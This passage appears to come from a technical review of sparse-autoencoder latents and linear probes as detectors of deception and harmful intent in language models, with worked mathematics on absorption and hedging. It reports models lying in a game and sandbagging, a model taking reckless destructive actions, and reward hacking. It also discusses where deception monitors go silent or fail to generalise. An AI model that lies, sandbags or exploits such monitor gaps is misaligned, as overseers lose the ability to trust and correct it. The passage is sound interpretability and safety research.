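Detecting harmful intent is closer to detecting deception, because it depends on the meaning of a whole prompt. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported negative results on this task. They trained detectors on about 4,000 prompts for the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Some prompts combined harmful requests with jailbreaks, wordings meant to get a model to comply. Others were harmless but looked dangerous, such as a request to count the words in a harmful text. To test the detectors in unfamiliar contexts, they used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks and disguises that didn't appear in training.

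The linear probe reached an AUROC of 1.0 in training and 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. No single latent fit even the training data well. Groups of five or more latents closed most of the gap with the linear probe on familiar prompts, but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. The researchers had expected the opposite, because a probe limited to a few meaningful latents should have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns.

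Silenced latents could explain these results. If particular kinds of harmful request have their own latents, no single latent covers them all, and a group selected on one set of jailbreaks leaves out latents that fire only on other jailbreaks. But the groups could also have produced these results by learning accidental patterns in the training prompts, and Smith and colleagues didn't check which latents were active on the prompts that were missed.

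One of their measurements does point to a different cause. When they trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation, AUROC fell by about 0.002 on familiar test prompts and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. Absorption leaves the general direction in the reconstruction, so at least this part of the loss looks like information the SAE failed to capture. Further training on chat data reduced the 0.048 drop to 0.039 and closed about half the gap between SAE probes and the linear probe, which also suggests that the original SAE had missed or poorly learned some chat-specific concepts.

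Smith and colleagues suspected a mixture of causes. The SAE might be missing important directions, and its latents might represent accidental patterns just as well as meaningful ones. Harmful intent might also not be a simple combination of the model's concepts. Expanding on this last possibility, one commenter suggested that the model could have its own concept that agrees with the benchmark's "harmful intent" 98% of the time. A latent for that concept would score worse than a probe trained on the benchmark's labels, even though the latent would describe the model more accurately.

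The interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that such experiments don't test how well an SAE breaks down activations. He would expect a sparse probe on even a perfect SAE to generalise little or no better than an ordinary probe. Neel Nanda, who worked on the DeepMind project, replied that a large gap still suggests the SAE hasn't found the right concepts. Marks's objection is sound for groups of latents, because choosing and weighting them depends on the labels. It doesn't help someone who wants to monitor harm with a single latent, since the best one couldn't fit even the training data.

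The linear probe also benefited from the SAE. The team inspected the SAE's latents and found that one of the best at separating the two classes fired on question marks, because only the harmless examples contained questions. They removed this and similar differences from the data before training the final probes, which might otherwise have learned them.

### Models that lie while their deception latents stay silent

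DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, directly examined latents with deception labels. They adapted a party game in which one player has a secret role and wins by getting elected. They gave each model an invented transcript of five rounds, told it that it had the secret role, and had it answer other players who demanded to know its allegiance. All 38 models lied at least once.

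The researchers checked whether SAE latents with relevant automatic labels fired when a Gemma 2 model lied. The latents labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts" were silent in most examples. Only a latent for secrecy in interactions fired reliably.

This closely resembles the exam problem, with secrecy in place of the composite. But DeLeeuw and colleagues didn't test whether the secrecy latent carries a deception direction, and they had no probe to show that the activations contained one. They suggest that the latents may be silent because their labels are wrong or because the computation is spread over many parts of the model. Two of the silent latents have labels about politics and news, so their silence in a party game is little evidence of failure. The other two may respond to text about deception,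 such as a story of betrayal, rather than to the model itself lying.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) show that such labels can mislead. They selected latents that were more active on reasoning than on other text, then inserted a few words associated with each latent into text that contained no reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, this activated between 45% and 90% of the latents. Similarly, a "deception" latent that mainly responds to words like "betrayed" would fire on a novel that uses those words but miss a fluent lie that doesn't.

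*The Secret Agenda* also reports trying to stop the lying by changing latents in Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers adjusted more than 100 hand-picked latents up or down, including one for "tactical deception and misdirection methods". Turning any single deception latent all the way down never produced an honest answer. Suppressing three latents at once occasionally did, but it also made the model's text much less coherent. The method did stop the model from mentioning bananas.

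This doesn't rule out absorption. If a general latent is already silent during a lie, switching it off changes nothing, and the latents that replaced it still supply the direction. The experiment would have been more informative if it had also removed the direction from the activation itself. There were also only 2 to 30 trials per model, and the prompt told the models to play ruthlessly to win.

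The same group also tested 149 prompts about insider trading. Average latent activations differed visibly between prompts on which the model made the trade and those on which it refused. But the latents that differed most were for securities regulation, financial transactions, trading code and quantity fields, so they may separate trading from refusing without representing deception. The group plotted the separation but did not present a detector with measured recall.

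### Probes on unfamiliar lies

Linear probes appeared to detect harmful intent almost without error, but they have done much worse on deception in new settings. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on role-play scenarios with Llama 3.1 8B and tested it on three other kinds of deception. The test sets came from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025). In two of them, the model has traded on inside information and has to either report on the trade or answer a direct question about it. In the third, sandbagging, the model deliberately performs below its ability.

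The role-play probe's AUROC was 0.87 for the direct question, 0.71 for the report and 0.61 for sandbagging. Probes trained on each of these three kinds scored between 0.87 and 0.95. The activations therefore contained the information, but the role-play probe used a poor direction to detect it.

To find a better direction, Yoo and Skapars split the role-play activations into 100 principal components, the directions along which they vary most. They then selected between 8 and 15 components for each test set and trained the probe on only those, still using only role-play examples. The score rose to 0.93 on the report and 0.83 on sandbagging. So a probe can learn a direction from role-play examples that works on insider trading, once the other components are removed. This is some evidence that the model represents deception similarly across settings.

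The evidence is limited because the components were selected using labelled examples from the new setting, and the selections were mostly different, with only five components appearing in more than one. Another version needed no such labels because a language model judged which components looked general. It reached 0.88 on the report, but only 0.66 on sandbagging.

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, compared ordinary probes with SAE probes on the same activations from Gemma 2 27B. They trained both on 1,000 examples of fabrication, omission and exaggeration, then tested them on four other kinds of lie. These are the results for the basic linear probe. Recall is at the default alarm threshold, and the last column is for a probe trained on the same kind of lie as the test:

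| Kind of lie | AUROC, activations | AUROC, SAE latents | Recall, activations | Recall, SAE latents | AUROC, same-kind probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about itself, as part of a game | 0.67 | 0.67 | 93% | 86% | 0.92 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 22% | 11% | 0.77 |
| Wrong answers to multiple-choice questions in a harmful context | 0.48 | 0.48 | 32% | 29% | 0.61 |
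| Denying that it has hazardous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 | 32% | 13% | 0.79 |

Recall alone is misleading in the top row, where an AUROC of 0.67 implies that the detector also raised many false alarms. In the other rows, both detectors performed close to chance or worse. The SAE probe had somewhat lower recall throughout. It might have missed lies that have their own latents, since it would have given little weight to latents that rarely fired in training. But the ordinary probe failed on the same lies, so the change of setting must explain most of the problem. Moustafa and colleagues didn't test whether the differences were statistically significant.

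The final column is also an imperfect upper bound. Those probes read the activations after the model is asked "Was your last response deceptive?", and the model may have computed the answer only then. According to Moustafa and colleagues, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues got nearly perfect results from a probe that used this question. Moustafa and colleagues' own version, trained on fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, scored between 0.43 and 0.58 on Gemma when tested on the four new kinds of lie.

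On another model, Mistral Small 3.1, the basic probe scored about 0.14 when the model denied having hazardous knowledge. This is far below chance, meaning the probe usually rated the lies as more honest than the truthful answers. Reversing its output would give a score of 0.86. Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the model represents this kind of lie in the opposite way to a fabrication. A simpler explanation is that the probe had learned something else, such as whether an answer makes a specific claim, which fabrications do and denials of knowledge don't.

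A probe can therefore fail as badly in a new setting as an absorbed latent does on the inputs where it should fire but doesn't. A probe is the better detector when a developer can collect labelled examples of the relevant kind of deception. Marks thinks interpretability is most useful when nobody can collect data that isolates what they want to detect.

### Deception latents in system cards

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes how the model was tested, lists SAE features among the "practical tools for investigating model behavior" that the company tried. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview describes large-scale monitoring of the model's activations during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards some behaviours over others. According to a third-party summary, *Section 4b*, an automated system identified SAE latents for concepts such as deception,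 reward hacking and evaluation awareness, then sampled training transcripts at intervals and flagged some of them.

In the card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. It says its interpretability analyses indicate that the model is aware these actions are transgressive when it takes them.

These uses all draw conclusions from internal signals that are present, and none treats a silent latent as evidence that deception is absent. The main risk is therefore a wrong label, as with the latents labeled as reasoning that fired on a few inserted words. A reviewer who reads the flagged transcripts can catch many such mistakes.

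Reading the flagged transcripts can't correct for what the latents miss. If only strong activations raise a flag, the system will also overlook cases of partial absorption. Monitoring several related concepts helps if one latent fires where another is silent, as the secrecy latent did in the party game. But a drop in deception flags during training would be weak evidence that the model had become more honest, because it might be deceiving in settings where other latents fire instead of the deception latent.

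People can check for missed deception without relying on the latents by reading a random sample of unflagged transcripts. If they read 1,000 and found no deception, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of the unflagged transcripts contain deception that a reader would recognise.

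## Does changing the training objective recover atomic features?

Researchers can try to train an SAE whose general latents don't have gaps, rather than work around the gaps afterward. These attempts also provide evidence about what split latents are. If a changed objective produces a deception latent that also fires in exams, and the SAE reconstructs activations almost as well as before, then training probably caused the gap. If reconstruction gets much worse, the narrow latents were probably carrying information that more general ones can't replace.

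### Penalising similar directions

In *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?*, Till proposed adding a term to the loss for latents whose decoder directions are similar:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{orth}} = \sum_{i<j} \lvert \cos(\mathbf{d}_i, \mathbf{d}_j) \rvert$$

A composite $(\mathbf{d}+\mathbf{e})/\sqrt{2}$ has a cosine of 0.71 with each of its parts, so a dictionary that contains all three directions incurs a penalty, while one with only $\mathbf{d}$ and $\mathbf{e}$ does not. The term has to apply to decoders because, in the worked example, the composite's encoder direction is already orthogonal to those of both simple latents.

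Till expected the penalty to make reconstruction much worse if the model's features are not close to perpendicular. If they are, he expected the SAE to find rare features that it previously had no room for. He also suggested checking that the ordinary SAE's latent for "the" in mathematical prose is roughly the sum of two latents from the penalised SAE, one for "the" and one for mathematics.

One commenter tried a version of the penalty on a one-layer model, using an SAE with 8,192 latents. The reconstruction score was 0.846 without the penalty (L0 of about 17) and 0.828 with it (L0 of about 18). If a perfect score is 1, the shortfall grew by about 12%. This was a single quick run that measured only the loss in reconstruction quality, and nobody reported whether "the" and mathematics had separated.

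The penalty also can't exclude every composite. In the toy model with two colours and two shapes, the diagonal composites are at the same angles to one another as the true features, so the penalty is the same for both dictionaries.

### Orthogonality at scale

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, applied the idea to SAEs with 65,536 latents on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. Comparing every pair would take about two billion cosines per training step. They instead shuffle the latents into eight groups at each step and penalise each latent's similarity to its nearest neighbour in the group:

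$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{orth}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big(\max_{j \in \text{group}(i),\, j \neq i} \cos(\mathbf{d}_i, \mathbf{d}_j)\Big)^2$$

They measured absorption and used a meta-SAE to measure composition, the extent to which latents combine simpler directions. At an L0 of 70, absorption was 65% lower than in traditional SAEs and composition was 15% lower. The average cosine similarity between a latent and its nearest neighbour was 2.7 times lower than in a BatchTopK SAE. The SAE explained slightly less of the variance in the activations, and replacing the real activations with either SAE's reconstruction worsened the model's predictions by about the same amount.

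So large reductions in absorption don't require much worse reconstruction. The smaller change in composition is harder to interpret. A latent can be far from its nearest neighbour and still overlap slightly with several others. For example, a direction with a cosine of 0.3 to each of four perpendicular directions has 36% of its squared length in their span, but its nearest-neighbour penalty is only 0.09. *Tree SAE* instead measures composition by the average nearest-neighbour cosine. An orthogonality penalty lowers that average directly, whatever the latents represent.

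It is also unclear how the penalty reduces absorption in cases like "short". That latent's cosine with the S probe was 0.12, so its overlap with a perfect S latent would add only 0.014 to the sum, compared with 0.5 for a latent that combined two features equally. If this many directions were chosen at random in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, nearest neighbours would have a cosine of about 0.09.

The penalty on a pair of latents is the same however often they fire, but the sparsity saved by merging two features grows with how often they occur together. We therefore expect merged latents for rare combinations to disappear first and those for common ones to survive. The original absorption rate counts each vocabulary entry once, so it could fall sharply while the most common words stayed absorbed.

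*Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) uses the squared overlaps of all pairs instead of nearest neighbours. For $m$ unit-length directions in $n$ dimensions, the average squared cosine can't fall below roughly $1/n - 1/m$. With the sizes in the Gemma experiment, this minimum corresponds to a typical cosine of 0.02. Much of an all-pairs penalty can therefore come from overlap that training cannot remove.

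### Comparing activations across inputs

Orthogonality penalties act on decoder directions, but absorption is a failure of a latent to fire. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *C2R* and propose penalizing activations. For each latent, they take the square root of the sum of its squared activations over a batch of inputs. They then add up these values for pairs of latents with similar decoders.

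The hierarchy from the absorption proof shows the effect. In this example, the parent occurs alone in 20 of 100 inputs and with its child in 5, always at strength 1. As before, $\delta$ is the amount of the parent's direction in the child's latent, and decoder directions have length one.

| Absorption $\delta$ | L1 over the batch | Jin and colleagues' penalty for the pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0 | 7.24 |
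| 1/3 | 28.6 | 7.07 |
| 1 | 27.1 | 7.63 |

L1 keeps falling as absorption increases. The batch penalty is highest at full absorption, so it pushes the other way, but its minimum is at one third instead of zero. The formulas in *C2R* give the minimum as

$$\delta^* = \frac{1}{\sqrt{R}+1}$$

where $R$ is the parent's total squared activation on inputs without the child, divided by the total squared strength of the child's own component. Here $R$ is 4. Jin and colleagues measured it on 4,555 absorption pairs in their SAEs and found a median of about 82, which gives a $\delta^*$ of 0.10. A parent latent that loses a tenth of its activation could still work as a detector.

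In 88.1% of the pairs, absorption was above this minimum, so the penalty would reduce it. Jin and colleagues report less splitting and absorption with no loss of reconstruction quality. But their penalty also weights each pair by its squared decoder cosine, so it should have little direct effect on cases like "short".

### Making the encoder match the decoder

In full absorption, the parent latent's decoder direction is $\mathbf{f}_1$, but its encoder direction is $\mathbf{f}_1 - \mathbf{f}_2$. An SAE with tied weights uses the same direction for both, so it cannot learn this solution.

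To see why, suppose the parent's latent has direction $\mathbf{f}_1$ and the child's latent has the absorbing direction $(\mathbf{f}_1+\mathbf{f}_2)/\sqrt{2}$, with tied weights and no thresholds. When both features are present, the latents fire at 1 and 1.41, and the reconstruction is $2\mathbf{f}_1 + \mathbf{f}_2$, which counts the parent twice. When only the parent is present, the child's latent still fires at 0.71, which also adds an error. Latents with the separate directions $\mathbf{f}_1$ and $\mathbf{f}_2$ reconstruct both inputs exactly.

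Tying the weights recovered all the true features in the four-feature toy model that produced absorption. It also recovered them with ten features in nine dimensions, where each feature overlapped with the others by about 0.1, but the reconstruction was no longer exact.

This drawback could be greater in a language model, because a tied encoder can't subtract interference from similar features. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that in SAEs trained on text embeddings, the encoder and decoder directions of the same latent had a mean cosine of 0.57, and they differed more for latents with close neighbours. Tied weights also don't rule out all composites, because the diagonals in the coloured-shapes toy model work equally well with them.

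A softer constraint pushes each latent's encoder direction to be perpendicular to every other latent's decoder direction. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) uses one, but it doesn't discourage absorption by itself. For the weights in the absorption proof,

$$(\mathbf{f}_1 - \delta\,\mathbf{f}_2)\cdot(\mathbf{f}_2 + \delta\,\mathbf{f}_1) = \delta - \delta = 0$$

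so the absorbing SAE satisfies the constraint perfectly at every $\delta$. The same architecture has another term that could help, which penalises the reconstruction error of its general, top-level latents alone.

### Nested dictionaries

Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, extend this idea to several levels. The smallest level might contain the first 128 latents, the next the first 512, and so on up to the full dictionary. Training adds up a separate reconstruction loss for each level:

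$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_m \rVert^2$$

where $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents. L1 versions also add a sparsity penalty at each level.

Suppose the smallest level contains the parent's latent but not the child's. On an input with both features, that level has a squared error of 1 if the parent's latent fires correctly, because only the child is missing, and 2 if the parent's latent does not fire. Full absorption therefore adds 1 to that level's loss on every such input, while reducing the full dictionary's sparsity penalty by only $0.59\lambda$.

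Matryoshka SAEs showed the least absorption on Gemma 2 2B but the most for first letters on GPT-2. Korznikov and colleagues also found that Matryoshka SAEs explained about 2% less variance than OrtSAE and needed 50% more compute to train than traditional SAEs.

### Feature hedging

The smaller levels of a Matryoshka SAE can mix correlated features, a different problem that *Feature Hedging* describes. Chanin and colleagues attribute this to the reconstruction loss, which can be lower when the SAE reconstructs several features imperfectly than when it reconstructs one perfectly.

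Take the same parent and child, with $p_{10} = 0.20$ and $p_{11} = 0.05$, but give the SAE a single tied latent in the direction $\cos\theta\,\mathbf{f}_1 + \sin\theta\,\mathbf{f}_2$. Ignoring biases and the sparsity penalty, minimising the squared error means maximising

$$p_{10}\cos^2\theta + p_{11}(\cos\theta + \sin\theta)^2$$

which gives

$$\tan 2\theta = \frac{2p_{11}}{p_{10}} = 0.5, \qquad \theta \approx 13^\circ$$

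At this angle, the latent's component along the child's direction is 0.24 times its component along the parent's. The average squared error is 0.038, compared with 0.050 for a latent that points exactly along $\mathbf{f}_1$. Chanin and colleagues trained a one-latent SAE on these frequencies and found a ratio of about a quarter in both the encoder and the decoder.

A larger L1 penalty didn't prevent hedging when the child feature occurred only with its parent, because including the child's component never made the latent fire more often. When the features were merely positively correlated, a strong penalty could prevent hedging. When they were negatively correlated, the latent learned a negative component of the missing feature, regardless of the penalty.

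A positive correlation between deception and exams can therefore cause the false alarms on honest exams described earlier. A negative correlation can cause misses. For example, if deception is unusually rare in recipes, hedging could subtract a recipe direction, so the latent would respond less to a lie in a recipe.

In the toy models, a second latent fixed hedging when features were correlated but not hierarchical. With a hierarchy, a second latent leads to absorption instead, so making an SAE narrower to avoid absorption brings hedging back.

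To measure hedging in Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. If an old latent contained part of a feature that now had its own latent, the old latent's decoder direction should move along the new latents' directions. As controls, they subtracted the movement along random directions and trained a copy without the extra latents. Hedging was much worse in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but those with 65,536 still had some. In one case, after a new latent formed for CSS style sheets in HTML, an old latent for "rel", an HTML attribute used to link them, lost part of the style-sheet direction.

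The smallest level of a Matryoshka SAE is a very narrow SAE, so it hedges. Hedging gives the parent's encoder a positive component along the child, while absorption gives it a negative one. Chanin and colleagues tried to make these components cancel by multiplying the inner level's loss by a constant $\beta$. In a toy model with one parent and three equally common children, the SAE showed absorption at $\beta = 0$ and hedging when $\beta$ was very large. At $\beta = 0.25$, it learned the features almost perfectly.

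No single value worked perfectly when the children had different frequencies. Even at the best value, the parent's latent still hedged slightly towards the most common child and had a slight gap for the rarest. A deception monitor would have that gap for the rarest kind of deception.

They also trained five-level SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, giving each level about three quarters of the weight of the next larger one. These SAEs did better than both standard Matryoshka and ordinary SAEs on tests that included sparse probing, and they scored well on absorption. The improvement in probing is useful evidence because it doesn't depend on spelling alone.

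### Keeping latents that affect predictions

Low reconstruction error doesn't show that the model uses a latent's direction. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, try to select latents that matter to the model. They estimate a latent's effect on a token's prediction as

$$\lvert f_i\;\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{d}_i \rvert$$

where $f_i$ is the latent's activation and $\mathbf{g}$ is the gradient, which describes how the model's next-token loss changes as the activation vector moves. This approximates the effect of removing the latent.

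One method trains a Matryoshka SAE on Gemma 2 2B and ranks the latents in its smallest level by the size of their strongest effects. It keeps the smallest group that accounts for 90% of the total, copies those latents' encoder directions into a new SAE and freezes them. The rest of the new SAE starts from random weights, and the process then repeats. After seven rounds, 197 latents had survived the last two selections. New SAEs built around these 197 improved on standard Matryoshka SAEs on several SAEBench measures, particularly absorption, but automated descriptions of their latents were much less accurate at the lowest L0 values.

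In the main version, the 197 latents are exempt from the sparsity limit, which weakens the training incentive to silence a parent latent among them. However, a version that included them in the limit showed similar trends, so the exemption can't explain the whole improvement.

Freezing an encoder direction prevents training from adding a new negative component along a child, but it also preserves any gap the direction already has. When Martin-Linares and Ling used random frozen directions instead, the SAE almost stopped using them. The selected directions are therefore useful for reconstruction, but this control doesn't show that they are atomic.

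### Training against a meta-SAE

In *MetaSAEs*, Matthew Levinson turns the decomposition test into a training penalty. He trains a small meta-SAE alongside the main one and penalises each decoder direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ that it reconstructs well:

$$p_i = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert \mathbf{d}_i - \hat{\mathbf{d}}_i \rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $\hat{\mathbf{d}}_i$ is the meta-SAE's reconstruction, and $\sigma^2$ controls how quickly the penalty falls as the error grows. With $\sigma^2 = 1$, a perfectly reconstructed direction has a penalty of 1, while one with 55% of its variance explained has a penalty of 0.64.

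Levinson tested this on GPT-2 large with 20,480 latents, and chose the settings mainly by how much they reduced the average size of $\phi$. This is the correlation between two latents' firing, treated as yes or no. If they fire on shares $q_1$ and $q_2$ of tokens, and together on a share $q_{12}$,

$$\phi = \frac{q_{12} - q_1 q_2}{\sqrt{q_1(1-q_1)\,q_2(1-q_2)}}$$

The average of $|\phi|$ over all pairs fell by 7.5%. Replacing the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction raised the model's next-token cross-entropy loss by 3.1%, compared with 2.5% for an ordinary SAE. The difference is small relative to the model's total loss but about a quarter of the increase the ordinary SAE causes. Squared reconstruction error rose by 9.3%.

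A lower $|\phi|$ is weak evidence that general latents keep firing, because absorption also lowers it. In the hierarchy from the absorption proof, $\phi$ is 0.40 if both latents fire correctly. With full absorption, the two latents never fire together and $\phi$ is $-0.11$, so $|\phi|$ falls by almost three quarters. *MetaSAEs* reports no absorption score that could show whether this happened.

Most of the examples also show a latent dividing into narrower ones. The ordinary SAE had one latent for "too", while the penalised SAE had one for excess ("too hot") and another for addition ("me too"). On Gemma 2 9B, a latent for "cookies" divided into one for food and one for web browsers. Separating unrelated meanings is useful, but it doesn't show that "deception" would still have a general latent.

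Language-model descriptions of the latents became more accurate, with the average score rising from 0.230 to 0.248 on a scale from $-1$ to 1, where 0 is chance. Levinson acknowledges that narrower latents can be easier to describe. The strongest penalty made the results worse, increasing both $|\phi|$ and the reconstruction error.

### What a small loss in reconstruction can show

The first-letter results are fairly good evidence that the way SAEs are trained causes many of the gaps. Other methods had already shown that the first-letter information is in the activations, and OrtSAE reduced the gaps while reconstructing the activations almost as well. This conclusion doesn't require the model's features to be perpendicular. But the gaps were measured on a spelling task, so we can't assume OrtSAE would reduce them as much for deception.

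The evidence about composites is weaker. Suppose the model represents the days of the week as seven evenly spaced points on a circle. Neighbouring days have a cosine similarity of 0.62, so an orthogonality penalty would push their latents apart. Four latents at right angles could still reconstruct every point on the circle, using at most two at a time. The SAE would then have fewer latents for particular days, with little increase in reconstruction error. That small increase would look like evidence against finer features that the model has.

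When training penalises decoder similarity, a fall in that similarity isn't independent evidence either. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) found that SAEs in toy models mixed features when their L0 was too high or too low, and that the average decoder similarity between latents was lowest at the correct L0. Some mixing in ordinary SAEs may therefore come from a badly chosen L0, which researchers could correct without adding a penalty. If they do add one, they can no longer use low similarity to tell whether the L0 is right.

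The result would be more convincing if the same general latent also appeared in SAEs trained without the penalty. *A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions* looks for this kind of stability and reports that larger SAEs recover a growing set of stable features on two embedding models. For deception, researchers would also need to check that the latent fires on passages about exams, and does so more reliably than the corresponding latent in an ordinary SAE with the same width and L0.
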